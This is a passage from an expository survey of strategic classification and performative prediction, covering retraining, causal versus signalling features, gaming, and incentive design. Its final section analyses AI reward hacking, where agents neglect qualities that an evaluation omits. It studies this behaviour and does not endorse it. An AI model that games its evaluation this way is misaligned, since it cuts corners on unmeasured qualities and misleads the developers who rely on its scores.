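Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model and an optimal one are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the data change. So if people respond weakly to the model, retraining gets close to the best one. But Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that L is often too large for this bound to be informative. They construct cases in which the only stable model is the worst one available.

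A small change to the worked example gives one such case. Suppose the feature's average value is 0.75θ, so it is zero when the weight θ is zero. The feature might be a certificate that people earn only if employers count it. Each round of retraining multiplies the weight by 0.75, so the weight shrinks toward zero. At zero, nobody earns the certificate, and zero is the best weight for the resulting data. Yet the performative risk is −0.25θ², which is highest at zero, so any other weight would have been better.

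### Ways to find the optimal model

To do better than retraining, a designer needs to learn how the data distribution D(θ) would change under models they haven't deployed. Methods for learning this differ in how much they assume about D(θ).

| Method | What the designer needs to know about D(θ) | What the method finds |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Nothing in advance, but fresh data after every deployment | A stable model, if responses are weak enough |
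| Trying nearby models | That performative risk has a single valley | The optimum, after many deployments |
| Ruling models out | An upper limit on the sensitivity ε | A model close to the optimum, after many deployments |
| Modelling the response | The general form of the response | The optimum, to the extent that the form is right |
| Learning the effect of predictions | That only outcomes respond, and data in which predictions varied | The optimum for those outcomes |

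A designer can deploy small variations of the current model, compare their losses and move in the direction that lowers the loss. This search can get stuck if the performative risk has several local minima. Miller and colleagues prove that it has only one if ε is at most γ/(2β), half the limit for retraining, and a further condition on D(θ) holds. Some kinds of response leave only one minimum even above this limit. In the worked example, any negative e does, so this method could find the optimum even where retraining diverges.

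A limit on ε lets the designer reject some models without deploying them. Suppose the designer in the worked example has tried weights of 1 and 0.5 and knows only that ε is at most 0.5. At a weight of 1, the feature's average value was 0.5. At 1.5, the average could be at most 0.25 higher, or 0.75, so the loss would be at least zero. The designer can rule out 1.5 because a weight of 0.5 has already achieved a loss of −0.25. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe an algorithm that uses such limits to decide which model to deploy next. The search gets much slower as the number of parameters grows.

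In Miller and colleagues' own two-stage method, the designer first deploys several models to estimate the response, then optimises as if the estimate were correct. A designer could also derive the response from people's manipulation costs. If the designer knows that the average value follows a straight line, observing 1 at a weight of zero and 0.5 at a weight of 1 is enough to work out e = −0.5 and the optimal weight. If the true response isn't a straight line, assuming one causes an error that more data won't remove. But Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that when data are scarce, a slightly wrong model of the response can beat a method that assumes very little.

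The last method suits cases where the prediction changes the outcome but not the other inputs. For example, a school might predict which pupils will drop out and then help those at risk, which affects whether they drop out but not their past grades. The designer can treat the prediction as one more input and learn how it affects the outcome. This requires some variation in the predictions, for example from deliberate randomisation. If pupils with the same record always get the same prediction, the data may not separate the effect of the record from the effect of the prediction.

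These methods have had little testing outside simulations. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records a real distribution map, and most experiments use real records but simulate how people respond. Real deployments are also slow, because loan applicants may take years to change their finances and the lender must then wait to see who defaults. A method that needs dozens of deployments could take longer than the loan product lasts.

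### Accurate predictions of events that react

In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a published forecast can come true even when people react to it. Suppose the outcome lies between 0 and 1 and changes continuously with the forecast. A graph of outcome against forecast must then meet the diagonal, where the two are equal, at least once. This result exposed a flaw in the economist Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 argument that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because people react to them.

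This proves that a correct forecast exists but doesn't give a practical way to find it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives an efficient method and drops the assumption of continuity. The aim is *calibration*, which means that events given a 30 per cent chance happen about 30 per cent of the time, overall and within groups the designer specifies. The method uses an algorithm that makes predictions one after another, choosing each to keep past errors from accumulating. Its guarantee holds even if an adversary picks the outcomes after seeing the predictions, so it also holds when people react to them. The final predictor picks at random among the prediction rules the algorithm used.

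Perdomo then shows that such a predictor can be as bad as any available. In one example, an event's true chance is always one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50 per cent or less, and one point below it otherwise, so no single forecast is exactly right. A predictor that switches at random between 50 per cent and very slightly more is right on average, but its mean squared error is about 0.25, no better than always forecasting 50 per cent. A forecast of zero would make the event happen only 1 per cent of the time and reduce the error to 0.01.

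Perdomo concludes that calibrated predictions are always achievable but often undesirable, though the proof establishes only that they can be undesirable. Lower error isn't necessarily desirable either. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a model that predicts which patients will die. Doctors may respond to a high predicted risk by withdrawing life-saving treatment, and the patient's death then makes the prediction accurate. Perdomo's guarantee that calibration is achievable covers only cases where predictions change outcomes but not features, so it doesn't apply to a lender whose applicants change their features.

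### Performative power

A designer can lower its performative risk by fitting current data better or by pushing people towards behaviour that suits the model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate these effects. If φ is the model now in use and Risk(θ, D) is the average loss of θ on data from D, then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [ Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ)) ].

The first term measures *learning* from current conditions, and the bracket measures *steering*, the change in loss that comes from changing the data. A large platform can do far more steering than a small one. *Performative power* measures this ability as the largest average change that a firm could cause in some recorded fact about its users:

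P = max over actions f of the average distance between z(u) and z_f(u),

where z(u) is what the record for user u would show without the action and z_f(u) is what it would show with it. An investigator has to specify which actions and which records count.

Under suitable conditions, P limits how much a firm can gain by steering people rather than fitting current data. P depends heavily on competition. In a model based on strategic classification, a monopolist has the most power, because people will spend up to the full value of the service to qualify for it. Two firms that offer perfect substitutes have none, because applicants have no reason to raise their scores by ten points for one lender if another would approve them as they are.

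Estimating the effect of a single action gives a lower limit on P. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report a 2024 randomised experiment in which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues used a browser extension to study the order of search results. Consistently ranking the top result lower could distort its traffic by as much as 66 per cent. Extending such a figure from individual users to everyone requires assuming that one user's clicks don't affect another's.

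Hardt and Mendler-Dünner apply the result to the European Commission's case over Google's treatment of rival shopping-comparison sites. Suppose that 80 per cent of a site's search visitors come from Google, that the site is in the top two results for 70 per cent of those visits, and that the effect is a fifth smaller than 66 per cent. Google could then influence

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 ≈ 30 per cent

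of the site's search traffic. They call this a conservative estimate, but it is a thought experiment. Only the 66 per cent comes from the experiment, and the answer would change in proportion to the assumed shares.

### Collective action by data subjects

Retraining also lets subjects influence the designer. One person who games a lender's rule has almost no effect on the next version, but a coordinated group can change what the model learns. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's model of *algorithmic collective action*, a fraction α of the population adopts a shared signal, such as a hidden watermark in their videos, and pairs it with the label they want the platform to learn. The platform trains on everyone's data, and the group succeeds if the platform later gives that label to content that carries the signal.

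Let ξ be the share of ordinary data that already carries the signal. If the platform learns the best possible predictor from the combined data, the chance of success is at least

1 − ξ(1 − α)/α.

A group that makes up 1 per cent of the population and uses a signal found in one ordinary case in a thousand would succeed at least 90 per cent of the time. It can succeed because the platform bases its treatment of the signal on the few cases that carry it, and the group supplies most of them. A weaker version of the result holds if the platform's predictor is imperfect or members can't change their labels.

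How much members gain from success depends on the platform's power over buyers. Suppose the platform's promotion raises a seller's revenue by b and the signal doesn't put off customers. The group's average gain is then at least b times its chance of success. Sellers therefore have more reason to organise when a platform's recommendations influence many buyers. Researchers have studied collective strategies for getting lesser-known musicians more exposure on streaming services and for raising prices on ride-hailing platforms.

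The theorem leaves out the effort of organising and the possibility that a platform will detect the signal and remove it from its training data. Borrowers would face a further difficulty because lenders train their models on repayment. A model would learn to favour applicants with an unusual feature only if enough of the people who adopted it repaid their loans.

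## Features that cause the outcome and features that only signal it

The lender's applicants raised their scores in ways that had no bearing on repayment. If they had paid off debts instead, some of them might have become better borrowers, and the lender would have had less reason to raise its cut-off. To tell these cases apart, a designer has to know how a subject's change to a feature affects the target, which correlations in past records don't reveal.

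*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) treats a subject's response as an *intervention*. The subject sets a feature to a new value, and this affects only what that feature causes. The paper's example is a software company that screens applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better programmers, applicants who contribute more to get hired will improve. If good programmers merely tend to contribute more, the extra contributions will change the company's prediction but not anyone's skill. The company's past data could look the same in both cases.

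They measure the improvement that a decision rule f brings about as

I(f) = E[ Y after people respond to f ] − E[ Y ],

where Y is the target. The first term is a counterfactual, because it asks what the target would have been for the same people, with the same backgrounds, if they had changed their features in response to the rule. If I(f) is positive, the rule incentivises improvement, and otherwise it incentivises gaming. Since I(f) is an average, some people may game a rule that counts as incentivising improvement.

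### A worked example

Suppose a pupil's later success is 2s + u, where s is weekly hours of study and u is an advantage from home that the school can't observe. The number of books at home is b = 10u, so the score 2s + 0.1b predicts success perfectly until the school publishes it.

Each family can then spend one unit of effort on raising its child's score. Buying ten books takes 0.2 units and adds 1 to the score, so spending the whole unit on books adds 5 to the score and nothing to success. An hour of study takes the whole unit and adds 2 to both the score and success, so families buy books. To compare the rules the school might use, assume that u is spread evenly between 0 and 6 and is unrelated to s.

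| Published rule | What families do | Change in success | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2s + 0.1b | Buy 50 books | 0 | 25 |
| 2s + 0.1b − 5 | Buy 50 books | 0 | 0 |
| 2s + 3 | Study one more hour | +2 | 3 |
| 2s + 0.03b + 2.1 | Study one more hour | +2 | 1.47 |

The school would get the second rule by refitting the first one to the new data. The second rule is perfectly accurate, because every family has bought the same number of books and the school can subtract their effect. It is also performatively stable and optimal, even though every family spends all its effort on books that nobody reads.

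The third rule drops books and uses the average advantage of 3 for everyone. The school can no longer tell a pupil with a large home advantage from one with none, but studying is now the only way to raise the score. The fourth rule keeps some of that information by giving books a weight of 0.03. Fifty books then add only 1.5 to the score, so an hour of study is still the better use of effort. The same is true for any weight below 0.04, as long as the school knows what books cost. A family that could get them at half price would buy them at any weight above 0.02.

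A rule can lead people to improve even if it scores none of the causes of the outcome. An exam result doesn't cause a pupil's knowledge, but if studying is easier than stealing the exam paper, a school that looks only at exam results will get pupils to study. Miller, Milli and Hardt give a formal example in which the rule scores only an effect of the target. People still raise a cause of the target, because changing the cause and the effect together is easier than changing the effect alone. To predict a rule's effects, a designer therefore needs to know how hard different changes are for people, as well as the causal relationships.

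### Why designing for improvement requires causal knowledge

Miller, Milli and Hardt consider a procedure that takes past data and a description of how hard it is for people to change their features, and returns a rule that incentivises improvement or reports that none exists. They prove that anyone who had such a procedure, and knew only which pairs of variables have a direct causal link, could use it to work out the direction of each link.

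The proof considers two variables, contributions and skill, one of which directly causes the other. It makes skill the target and gives the procedure a set of costs under which changing contributions is free and changing anything else costs more than any score is worth. If skill causes contributions, changing contributions can't affect skill, because these causal graphs don't allow loops. No rule can then lead people to improve their skill, so the procedure has to report failure.

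The theorem assumes that if contributions cause skill, some change in contributions would raise average skill. A rule can reward exactly that change, so the procedure has to return a rule. The right change may depend on where a person started, so the proof also lets the rule use a copy of each person's original contributions that is too difficult to alter. Whether the procedure succeeds or fails shows the direction of the causal link, and repeating the test for each linked pair shows the direction of every link.

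Past data alone generally can't settle these directions, so no procedure can do this reliably without causal knowledge from somewhere else. Causal inference is often possible, and the theorem only implies that designers can't avoid it. Miller, Milli and Hardt stress that this is not a hardness result like the one for general cost functions. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) describes designing good rules as equivalent to identifying the causal model, which is somewhat stronger than what the theorem proves. A school that knows only that studying helps can write a good rule without knowing the rest of the causal model.

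Some earlier models implicitly assumed causal knowledge. Their cost functions assigned a cost to a change only if it made a person better qualified, and larger improvements had higher costs. Miller, Milli and Hardt point out that anyone with such a function could find the causes of the target by checking which changes have a cost.

### Accuracy, improvement and causal estimation

*Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) distinguishes three aims that the designer of a decision rule may have. The first is accuracy, which means minimising the squared error of the predictions after people have responded to the rule. The second is improvement, which means making the average outcome after those responses as good as possible. The third is to match the rule's weights to the true causal effects of the features, perhaps to plan other policies.

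They use the example of a car insurer to show how these aims can conflict. The insurer can see whether a customer owns a car, drives a minivan or has a motorcycle licence, but not how defensively the customer drives. In the example, only the licence and defensive driving reduce accidents, by one unit each. Customers can respond to the insurer's prices in two ways. Buying a new car makes them drive more defensively to protect it, which reduces accidents by two units. Learning to ride a motorcycle gives them a licence, which reduces accidents by one unit, but also a taste for thrills that makes them drive less defensively, which adds two units, for a net increase of one.

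| Feature the insurer rewards | Accuracy | Improvement | Causal estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning a car | Worse, because people who already had cars get a discount without becoming safer | Better, because new buyers drive more carefully | Wrong, because ownership itself prevents no accidents |
| Driving a minivan | Better, because careful parents often drive minivans | None, because buying one makes nobody safer | Wrong, because the minivan itself prevents no accidents |
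| Having a motorcycle licence | Worse, because new riders have more accidents than the rule predicts | Worse, for the same reason | Right, because the licence itself does reduce accidents |

The three aims conflict because the designer can't see defensive driving. Shavit and colleagues state that if the designer can see every feature that affects the outcome, the true causal weights satisfy all three aims. This is clearly true for accuracy and estimation, but it needs a qualification for improvement. With the true weights, people put in exactly as much effort as the better outcome is worth. But by the paper's formula, a designer who has a fixed total weight to distribute and wants the best possible outcomes should put extra weight on features that are easy to change.

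Choosing weights for accuracy also involves a tradeoff. Shavit and colleagues show that, if people's responses are unrelated to their original features, the rule's error is a constant plus two parts. The first is its error on people as they were before responding, which is smaller if the rule uses informative signals such as the minivan. The second is its error in predicting how the responses will change outcomes, which is smaller if the weights match the causal effects. The more people respond, the more the second part matters.

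### Learning causes from people's responses

A designer who publishes rules can learn from more than past data, because each new rule is an experiment. Shavit and colleagues use this to get around the theorem. In the school example, the school would first publish no rule and record that year's average success. It would then reward only books for one intake and only study for another. Average success would stay the same when the school rewarded books and rise when it rewarded study.

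This takes one more round than there are visible features, or a single round if the designer tries the rules on separate groups at the same time. It also detects hidden side effects, so the insurer would find that rewarding car ownership reduces accidents even if it had never thought of defensive driving. But the trial rules predict badly while in use, and the designer has to wait for outcomes. Shavit and colleagues therefore recommend the approach for outcomes that arrive soon, such as short-term creditworthiness, rather than long-term career success.

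A bank may be unwilling to lend on the basis of one feature at a time. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2020) examines what a designer can learn from ordinary retraining instead. In its model, each person has a fixed budget and spends it on the feature that raises the score most per unit spent. The designer periodically refits the rule by least squares to all the data so far. Suppose a university finds that students whose parents arrive in an expensive car on visit day tend to do well. If it gives weight to the car, families will rent expensive ones, the correlation will weaken and the next refit will reduce the weight. The weight on high-school grades remains, because the effort people put into those grades also improves their results at university.

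Bechavod and colleagues prove that the weights approach the true causal effects as more people change each feature, provided that the designer chooses suitably when several sets of weights fit equally well. The proof also requires that no hidden cause of success is related to the recorded features. The school example doesn't meet this condition, because the number of books reflects the hidden advantage u. If the school refits to the latest intake alone, the number of books still tracks u perfectly and its weight stays at 0.1. If it refits to equal numbers of pupils from before and after publication, some of the variation in books is unrelated to u, and the weight falls to about 0.032, which is low enough for the next families to choose study. But the number of books is still correlated with u, so later refits could raise the weight again.

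*Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (Harris, Ngo and colleagues, 2021) deals with hidden causes by using the published rule as an *instrument*, something that changes the features and affects the outcome only through them. Suppose the school picks half the families at random and tells them that books count. These families end up with 50 more books on average than the others, but their children are no more successful, so the effect of a book is 0/50, or zero. In a similar trial with study, pupils study one hour more and gain 2 in success, which gives the correct effect of 2 per hour. The hidden advantage is the same on average in both halves, so it doesn't distort either figure.

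Two-stage least squares, a standard method, extends this calculation to several features and many rules. The designer can make small random changes to an otherwise normal rule, or use records of past rules if those rules differed for reasons unrelated to who was applying. Smaller changes disrupt applicants less but slow the learning. Under Harris and colleagues' error bound, a designer who halves the variance of the weights needs four times as many people for the same guarantee.

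The researchers tested the method on data modelled on the admissions records of 1,000 students. They assumed that high-school grades affect college grades and that scores on the SAT, a college admissions test, do not. They also added a hidden difference in background that affects all three. With ordinary regression, 100 more SAT points appeared to raise a student's college grade average by about 0.05, when the true effect in the data was zero. The new method's estimates approached the correct values over 5,000 rounds. Because the researchers assumed that SAT scores have no effect, the result is evidence only that the method can recover a known answer.

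The method assumes that relationships are linear and that people know the rule and best-respond to it. Harris and colleagues say designers need to check these assumptions before relying on the estimates. The method also fails if the rule leads people to change a hidden cause of the outcome. In the insurance example, it would treat the reduction in accidents from defensive driving as an effect of owning a car. That estimate would still help an insurer that wants fewer accidents, but would mislead one that wants to know the effect of car ownership by itself.

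### Whether to use only causal features

If gaming works through signals, a designer might use only causes. Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023) explain in *Causal Strategic Classification* that when people change a signal, they change both how common each value is and what it means. In the school example, a home with 50 books had an advantage of 5 before publication and has an advantage of zero afterwards. When people change a cause, they change only how common each value is. More pupils study four hours, but those pupils still achieve 8 plus the same average home advantage, so the school's predictions remain correct. This holds only if study and home advantage are unrelated. If advantaged pupils had studied more to begin with, the pupils who newly study four hours would have less advantage than those who already did, and the average would fall.

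*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) proves that a rule based only on causes can sometimes classify everyone correctly. Suppose that pupils pass the school's course if 2s + u is at least 10, where s is hours of study and u is home advantage. Whatever their home advantage, pupils who study at least five hours will pass and those who study less than two will fail. Suppose also that the school admits everyone who studies at least five hours, and that applicants are willing to add up to three hours to get in. Everyone who started between two and five will reach five and pass. Those who started lower can't reach the cut-off and would have failed. If applicants are willing to add more, the rule still makes no mistakes, because anyone who reaches five hours passes.

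If applicants will add only one hour, however, the school rejects some pupils who would have passed because of their home advantage. Even when the rule works perfectly, a pupil with three hours of study and an advantage of 6 has to study two more hours, despite already being on course to pass. Góis and colleagues find that people lose in the short term when an institution starts to anticipate their responses. Those people may gain in the long term if being accepted and then failing is harmful enough, as when someone gets a mortgage, defaults and loses the home.

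Harris and colleagues also argue from fairness. Two pupils may be alike in everything that causes success, including how easily they can improve, while only one has parents who can afford more books. A rule that counts books gives them different scores, and such gaps have no general limit. A rule that uses the true causal weights avoids them. A later section describes how AI researchers have applied similar reasoning to reward models.

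However, causal features are less safe than these results suggest. Income helps a borrower repay, but the income reported on a form is an effect of actual income, and an applicant can inflate it without becoming better able to repay. Bechavod and colleagues make the same point about pupils who cheat in an exam. Cheating raises their marks without improving their knowledge, and the designer learns nothing about causes from it. A designer who relies on causal features therefore has to verify them.

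Even when a feature has been verified as a cause of the outcome, people may change it only temporarily. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, cite research on car insurers that monitor customers' driving for a limited period to set prices. Drivers changed their behaviour during that period, which made the insurers' predictions worse.

A designer who ignores signals also loses the information they contain. Horowitz and Rosenfeld tested this on records of card fraud and spam, simulating people's responses and treating a fitted model as the true causal relationship. On the fraud data, their method, which uses both causes and signals, was 86.6 per cent accurate, compared with 78.4 per cent for a method that anticipated gaming but assumed that outcomes never change. Repeated retraining on causes alone improved over time, but much less than their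 method did. The extra accuracy left the simulated people worse off on average, although more of them had improved their outcomes. Their average benefit from the decisions, minus what they gave up to change their features, was −0.48 with the new method and −0.16 with the method that assumed fixed outcomes.

In the spam experiment, Horowitz and Rosenfeld made one cause helpful within the range of the original data and harmful beyond it. The older method pushed people past that range and turned 7.2 per cent of cases from good outcomes into bad ones. Because it assumed that outcomes would not change, it appeared to be 91.2 per cent accurate, but its real accuracy was 84.0 per cent. Knowing that a feature causes the outcome is therefore not enough to prevent harm if the rule leads people to values outside the original range.

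Kühne and colleagues suggest a better dividing line, which lets the designer use causes of the target together with any of its effects that people can't manipulate, directly or indirectly. They prove that, for two common kinds of goals subjects might have, this predicts at least as well as using causes alone. The same reasoning applies to signals of a hidden cause. If the school had counted each family's books years before it thought of using them, the count would still indicate home advantage and nobody could change it. The useful test of a feature is therefore how easily people can change the record without changing the target.

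### Is "gaming" a moral verdict?

Most models of strategic classification assume that people's responses are gaming. *Who's Gaming the System?* (2024) assumes that gaming explains any difference between the rate of decisions an agent reports and the true rate. *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility* (2026) assumes that people can change the features that determine who gets a treatment without changing their outcomes. Miller, Milli and Hardt test for gaming instead of assuming it, but they acknowledge that the word often carries a moral judgement, usually from the point of view of whoever runs the system.

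Laufer, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Evaluation*, object that the designer may be the one behaving badly. They add society as a third party, with its own view of what an evaluation should reward. Their main example is a law firm whose partners like to talk about golf with applicants, because golfers tend to come from the same privileged background as the partners. Some law schools offer golf lessons, often aimed at women, so that their students won't be left out. Suppose a capable student takes these lessons and gets the job. The lessons don't make her a better lawyer, so by the causal definition she has gamed the interview, but she has also overcome an unfair barrier, and the firm has hired a good lawyer. Laufer and colleagues conclude that the moral standing of a strategy often depends on that of the evaluation that prompted it.

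One reply is that the causal definition doesn't have to imply blame, because it classifies responses by whether they change a given target. A critic who thinks the designer has chosen the wrong target can substitute a better one and use the same mathematics. Laufer and colleagues also offer their own model as a precise starting point for discussing the ethical questions, and don't claim that it settles them.

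The reply works for disputes about the target, but the designer's mistakes raise another problem. By the causal definition, a qualified applicant at 603 who buys points to reach the lender's cut-off of 610 is gaming, although the lender's rule depends on such purchases. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), a law paper, defines gaming more narrowly, as behaviour that makes people appear more eligible than they are, and treats responses that correct a system's errors as a benefit to society. By that definition, the applicant at 603 is not gaming, but an unqualified applicant at 595 is gaming if they buy enough points to get a loan. To discourage only the second applicant, a designer must already know who was qualified, which is what the score was meant to show.

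## Steering effort when several things are measured

In the school example, families chose between books and study based on how much each counted toward the published score. Employers also have to decide how much each measure should count when they want several things from their staff and can measure only some of them.

### When a weaker reward works better

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, set out to explain why so many employees earn a fixed wage when economic theory implied that employers should pay for results. Their answer is that most jobs have several parts, and rewarding one can draw effort away from the others. They cite a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected the teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills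 tested. Paying factory workers by the piece can likewise raise output but lead to worse quality or badly maintained machines.

Suppose a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which a test measures, and thinking skills, which no test measures. The school values a unit of effort on them at B₁ and B₂. The teacher cares about both and would do some of each without a bonus, but each extra unit on basic skills displaces s units on thinking skills. If the test is accurate, the best bonus per unit of basic skills is

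α = B₁ − sB₂.

One more unit of basic skills is worth B₁ to the school but reduces thinking skills by s units. If a unit of either skill is worth 1 and s is 0.5, the bonus should be 0.5. If s is 1, the school should pay no bonus, however good the test is. If s is negative, because work on basic skills makes thinking skills easier to teach, the bonus should be larger than B₁. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula, s comes from the teacher's cost of effort, and a noisy test lowers the best bonus further if the teacher dislikes risk.

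Holmstrom and Milgrom use the same reasoning to explain why contracts for home remodelling rarely reward builders for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. A builder can save time by paying less attention to detail, which a homeowner can't easily measure. They prove that a fixed fee is best if the builder can move attention freely between speed and detail, a job done with no attention to detail is worthless, and the builder is willing to do a reasonable amount of work for the fixed fee. In commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality more easily, contracts often do reward finishing on time.

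Besides weakening the reward, an employer can forbid activities that compete for the employee's time, or give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. The first person can then earn a large bonus without neglecting anything. But some tasks can't be separated, such as working fast and working carefully on the same product.

The evidence that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite fits their theory but doesn't test it directly. For example, Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein studied why some electronics firms employed their own sales staff while others used independent agents on commission. The best predictor of an in-house sales force was managers' belief that an individual's sales were hard to measure. The theory predicts this pattern, but so might other accounts of why firms hire employees.

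### A grade made from two scores

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) study a situation in which a valuable activity raises several measures at once. In their main example, a student can raise both their test and homework scores by studying, or raise just one by cheating on the test or copying homework answers. The teacher wants the student to spend all their effort on studying, but sees only the two scores and can't directly observe whether the student studied.

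| One unit of effort on | Adds to test | Adds to homework | Adds to grade if only the test counts | Adds to grade if each counts for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studying | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cheating on the test | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Copying homework | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

The student would do best by cheating if only the test counted, and by copying if only homework counted. Combining the scores can make studying the best choice, because only studying raises both. If the test has a weight of w and homework has a weight of 1 − w, studying adds 2 to the grade, cheating adds 3w and copying adds 3(1 − w). Studying is best when w is between one-third and two-thirds.

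If cheating and copying each add 5, no weights make studying the best choice. Cheating and copying now contribute 5w and 5(1 − w) to the grade, and at least one of these is 2.5 or more, compared with 2 from studying. A more complicated formula wouldn't help either, as long as it never penalises higher scores. A student can match both scores from a full unit of study by spending 0.4 units of effort on cheating and 0.4 on copying, then use the remaining 0.2 to raise them further. In the original example, matching them this way would take two-thirds of a unit for each score, or 1.33 units in total, so it isn't worthwhile.

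Kleinberg and Raghavan generalise this argument. In their model, a subject has a fixed budget of effort to divide among any number of activities. If xⱼ is the effort spent on activity j, feature i has the value

Fᵢ = fᵢ(Σⱼ aⱼᵢxⱼ),

where aⱼᵢ is how much activity j contributes to feature i, and fᵢ is an increasing function that may have diminishing returns. A rule is *monotone* if raising the features never lowers the score and there is always at least one feature that would raise it. The theorem states that if any monotone rule makes a particular division of effort a best response, some linear rule does too. A linear rule is a weighted sum of features, with no negative weights. A division counts as a best response even if it ties with others.

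The proof involves finding the least effort that can replace the desired effort without lowering any feature. If the replacement takes less effort than the original, the subject will prefer it under every monotone rule, because the effort saved can raise the score. Otherwise, a standard result about linear programming guarantees that suitable weights exist. An efficient algorithm can find them or show that there are none.

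The theorem means designers don't have to choose between a simple published score and good incentives, at least within this model. It also helps them see what went wrong when no weights work. A teacher in that position should change the measures or make gaming harder. Supervising the test would be enough if cheating then added 3 instead of 5, even if copying still added 5. The teacher could then give the test a weight between 0.6 and 0.67.

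But adding a measure doesn't always help. Suppose practising reading adds 3 to a reading test, practising maths adds 3 to a maths test, and learning test-taking tricks adds 2 to both. If only the reading test counts, pupils practise reading. If both tests count equally, practising either subject adds 1.5 to the grade and learning tricks adds 2, so pupils learn tricks. The teacher can get pupils to practise either subject alone, but no monotone grading rule will get them to practise both. Kleinberg and Raghavan use such conflicts to prove that finding the best achievable mix of activities can be NP-hard when there are many to choose from.

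### Students who differ

The theorem assumes that the designer knows what each activity does for the subject, and that all subjects are alike. Suppose instead that one student gains 5 from cheating and 3 from copying, while another gains 3 from cheating and 5 from copying. The first will study only if the test's weight is between 0.33 and 0.4, and the second only if it is between 0.6 and 0.67, so no single set of weights gets both to study.

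A nonlinear rule can succeed here. If the grade is the lower of the two scores, a student who games has to raise both. For either student, raising each score by 2 takes one unit of study or 0.4 + 0.67 = 1.07 units of cheating and copying, so both study. *Multiagent Evaluation Mechanisms* (Alon, Dobson and colleagues, 2020) analyses populations of this kind. According to *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026), the 2020 paper proves that nonlinear rules can achieve more than linear ones when subjects differ.

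The same review describes a version of the model with several rounds, in which real improvements last but people have to repeat any gaming each round. A student who studies this term will find next term's work easier, while one who copied will have to copy again. This difference lets the designer induce more kinds of desirable effort.

Kleinberg and Raghavan also assume that subjects always want a higher score and divide their effort perfectly. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) drops both assumptions. Its subjects only want to pass, and may not fully understand the rule or what causes what. The second change matters for any rule that depends on fine differences in weights, since most participants in Ebrahimi and colleagues' experiment misallocated their hours when the weights were unequal, even with an accurate chart.

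### AI agents and the qualities an evaluation omits

AI researchers have adapted these models to systems that optimise a reward. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) consider an agent whose objective includes only some of the attributes its designer values, all of which compete for limited resources. They prove that if the agent's optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were above that level, the agent could lower it and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute.

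In one example, the designer of a recommendation system values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being equally. The squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100, so the best choice is 5 for each, a total of 20. If diversity and well-being can fall to zero, a system that optimises only revenue and engagement, weighted equally, reduces them to zero and raises the other two to about 7.1 each, for a total of about 14.1.

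*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, by Jiacheng Wang and Jinbin Huang, carries Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis over to AI agents more directly. Wang and Huang assume that an answer has several qualities, that the evaluation covers only some of them, that the agent responds to the evaluation and that its effort is limited. Effort here means computation. Effort eᵢ on quality i produces gᵢ(eᵢ), with diminishing returns, and the developer values each unit of that quality at wᵢ. The agent behaves as if it valued each unit at

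vᵢ = λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers quality i, and
vᵢ = (1 − λ)wᵢ if it doesn't,

where rᵢ is the reward for quality i and λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation, rather than the developer's actual goals, drives the agent's behaviour.

At the agent's best division of effort, the last unit spent on each quality adds the same amount, so vᵢgᵢ′(eᵢ) is the same for every quality. At the developer's ideal division, wᵢgᵢ′(eᵢ) is the same for every quality instead. The ratio vᵢ/wᵢ is 1 − λ for every omitted quality and higher for every covered one. If an omitted quality received its ideal effort or more, every covered quality would receive more than its ideal effort, and the total would exceed the budget. So every omitted quality receives too little, provided both divisions put some effort into every quality.

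Suppose accuracy and clarity are worth 1 each, the evaluation covers only clarity, and each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it. The agent has 100 units of effort, λ is 0.5 and the reward for clarity is 1. Then v is 1 for clarity and 0.5 for accuracy, so the agent spends 80 units on clarity and 20 on accuracy. The total value is 13.4, compared with 14.1 for an even split. If the developer triples the reward for clarity, accuracy gets 6 units and the total value falls to 12.1.

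Wang and Huang call vᵢ/wᵢ the *distortion index* and propose that developers calculate it before release to predict where an agent will cut corners. With a fixed budget, whether a quality gets too much effort depends on how its index compares with those of the others. Wang and Huang say that a covered quality gets too much effort only if its reward exceeds its true value, but in the example clarity gets 30 units too many when its reward and its value are both 1.

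### What the result needs

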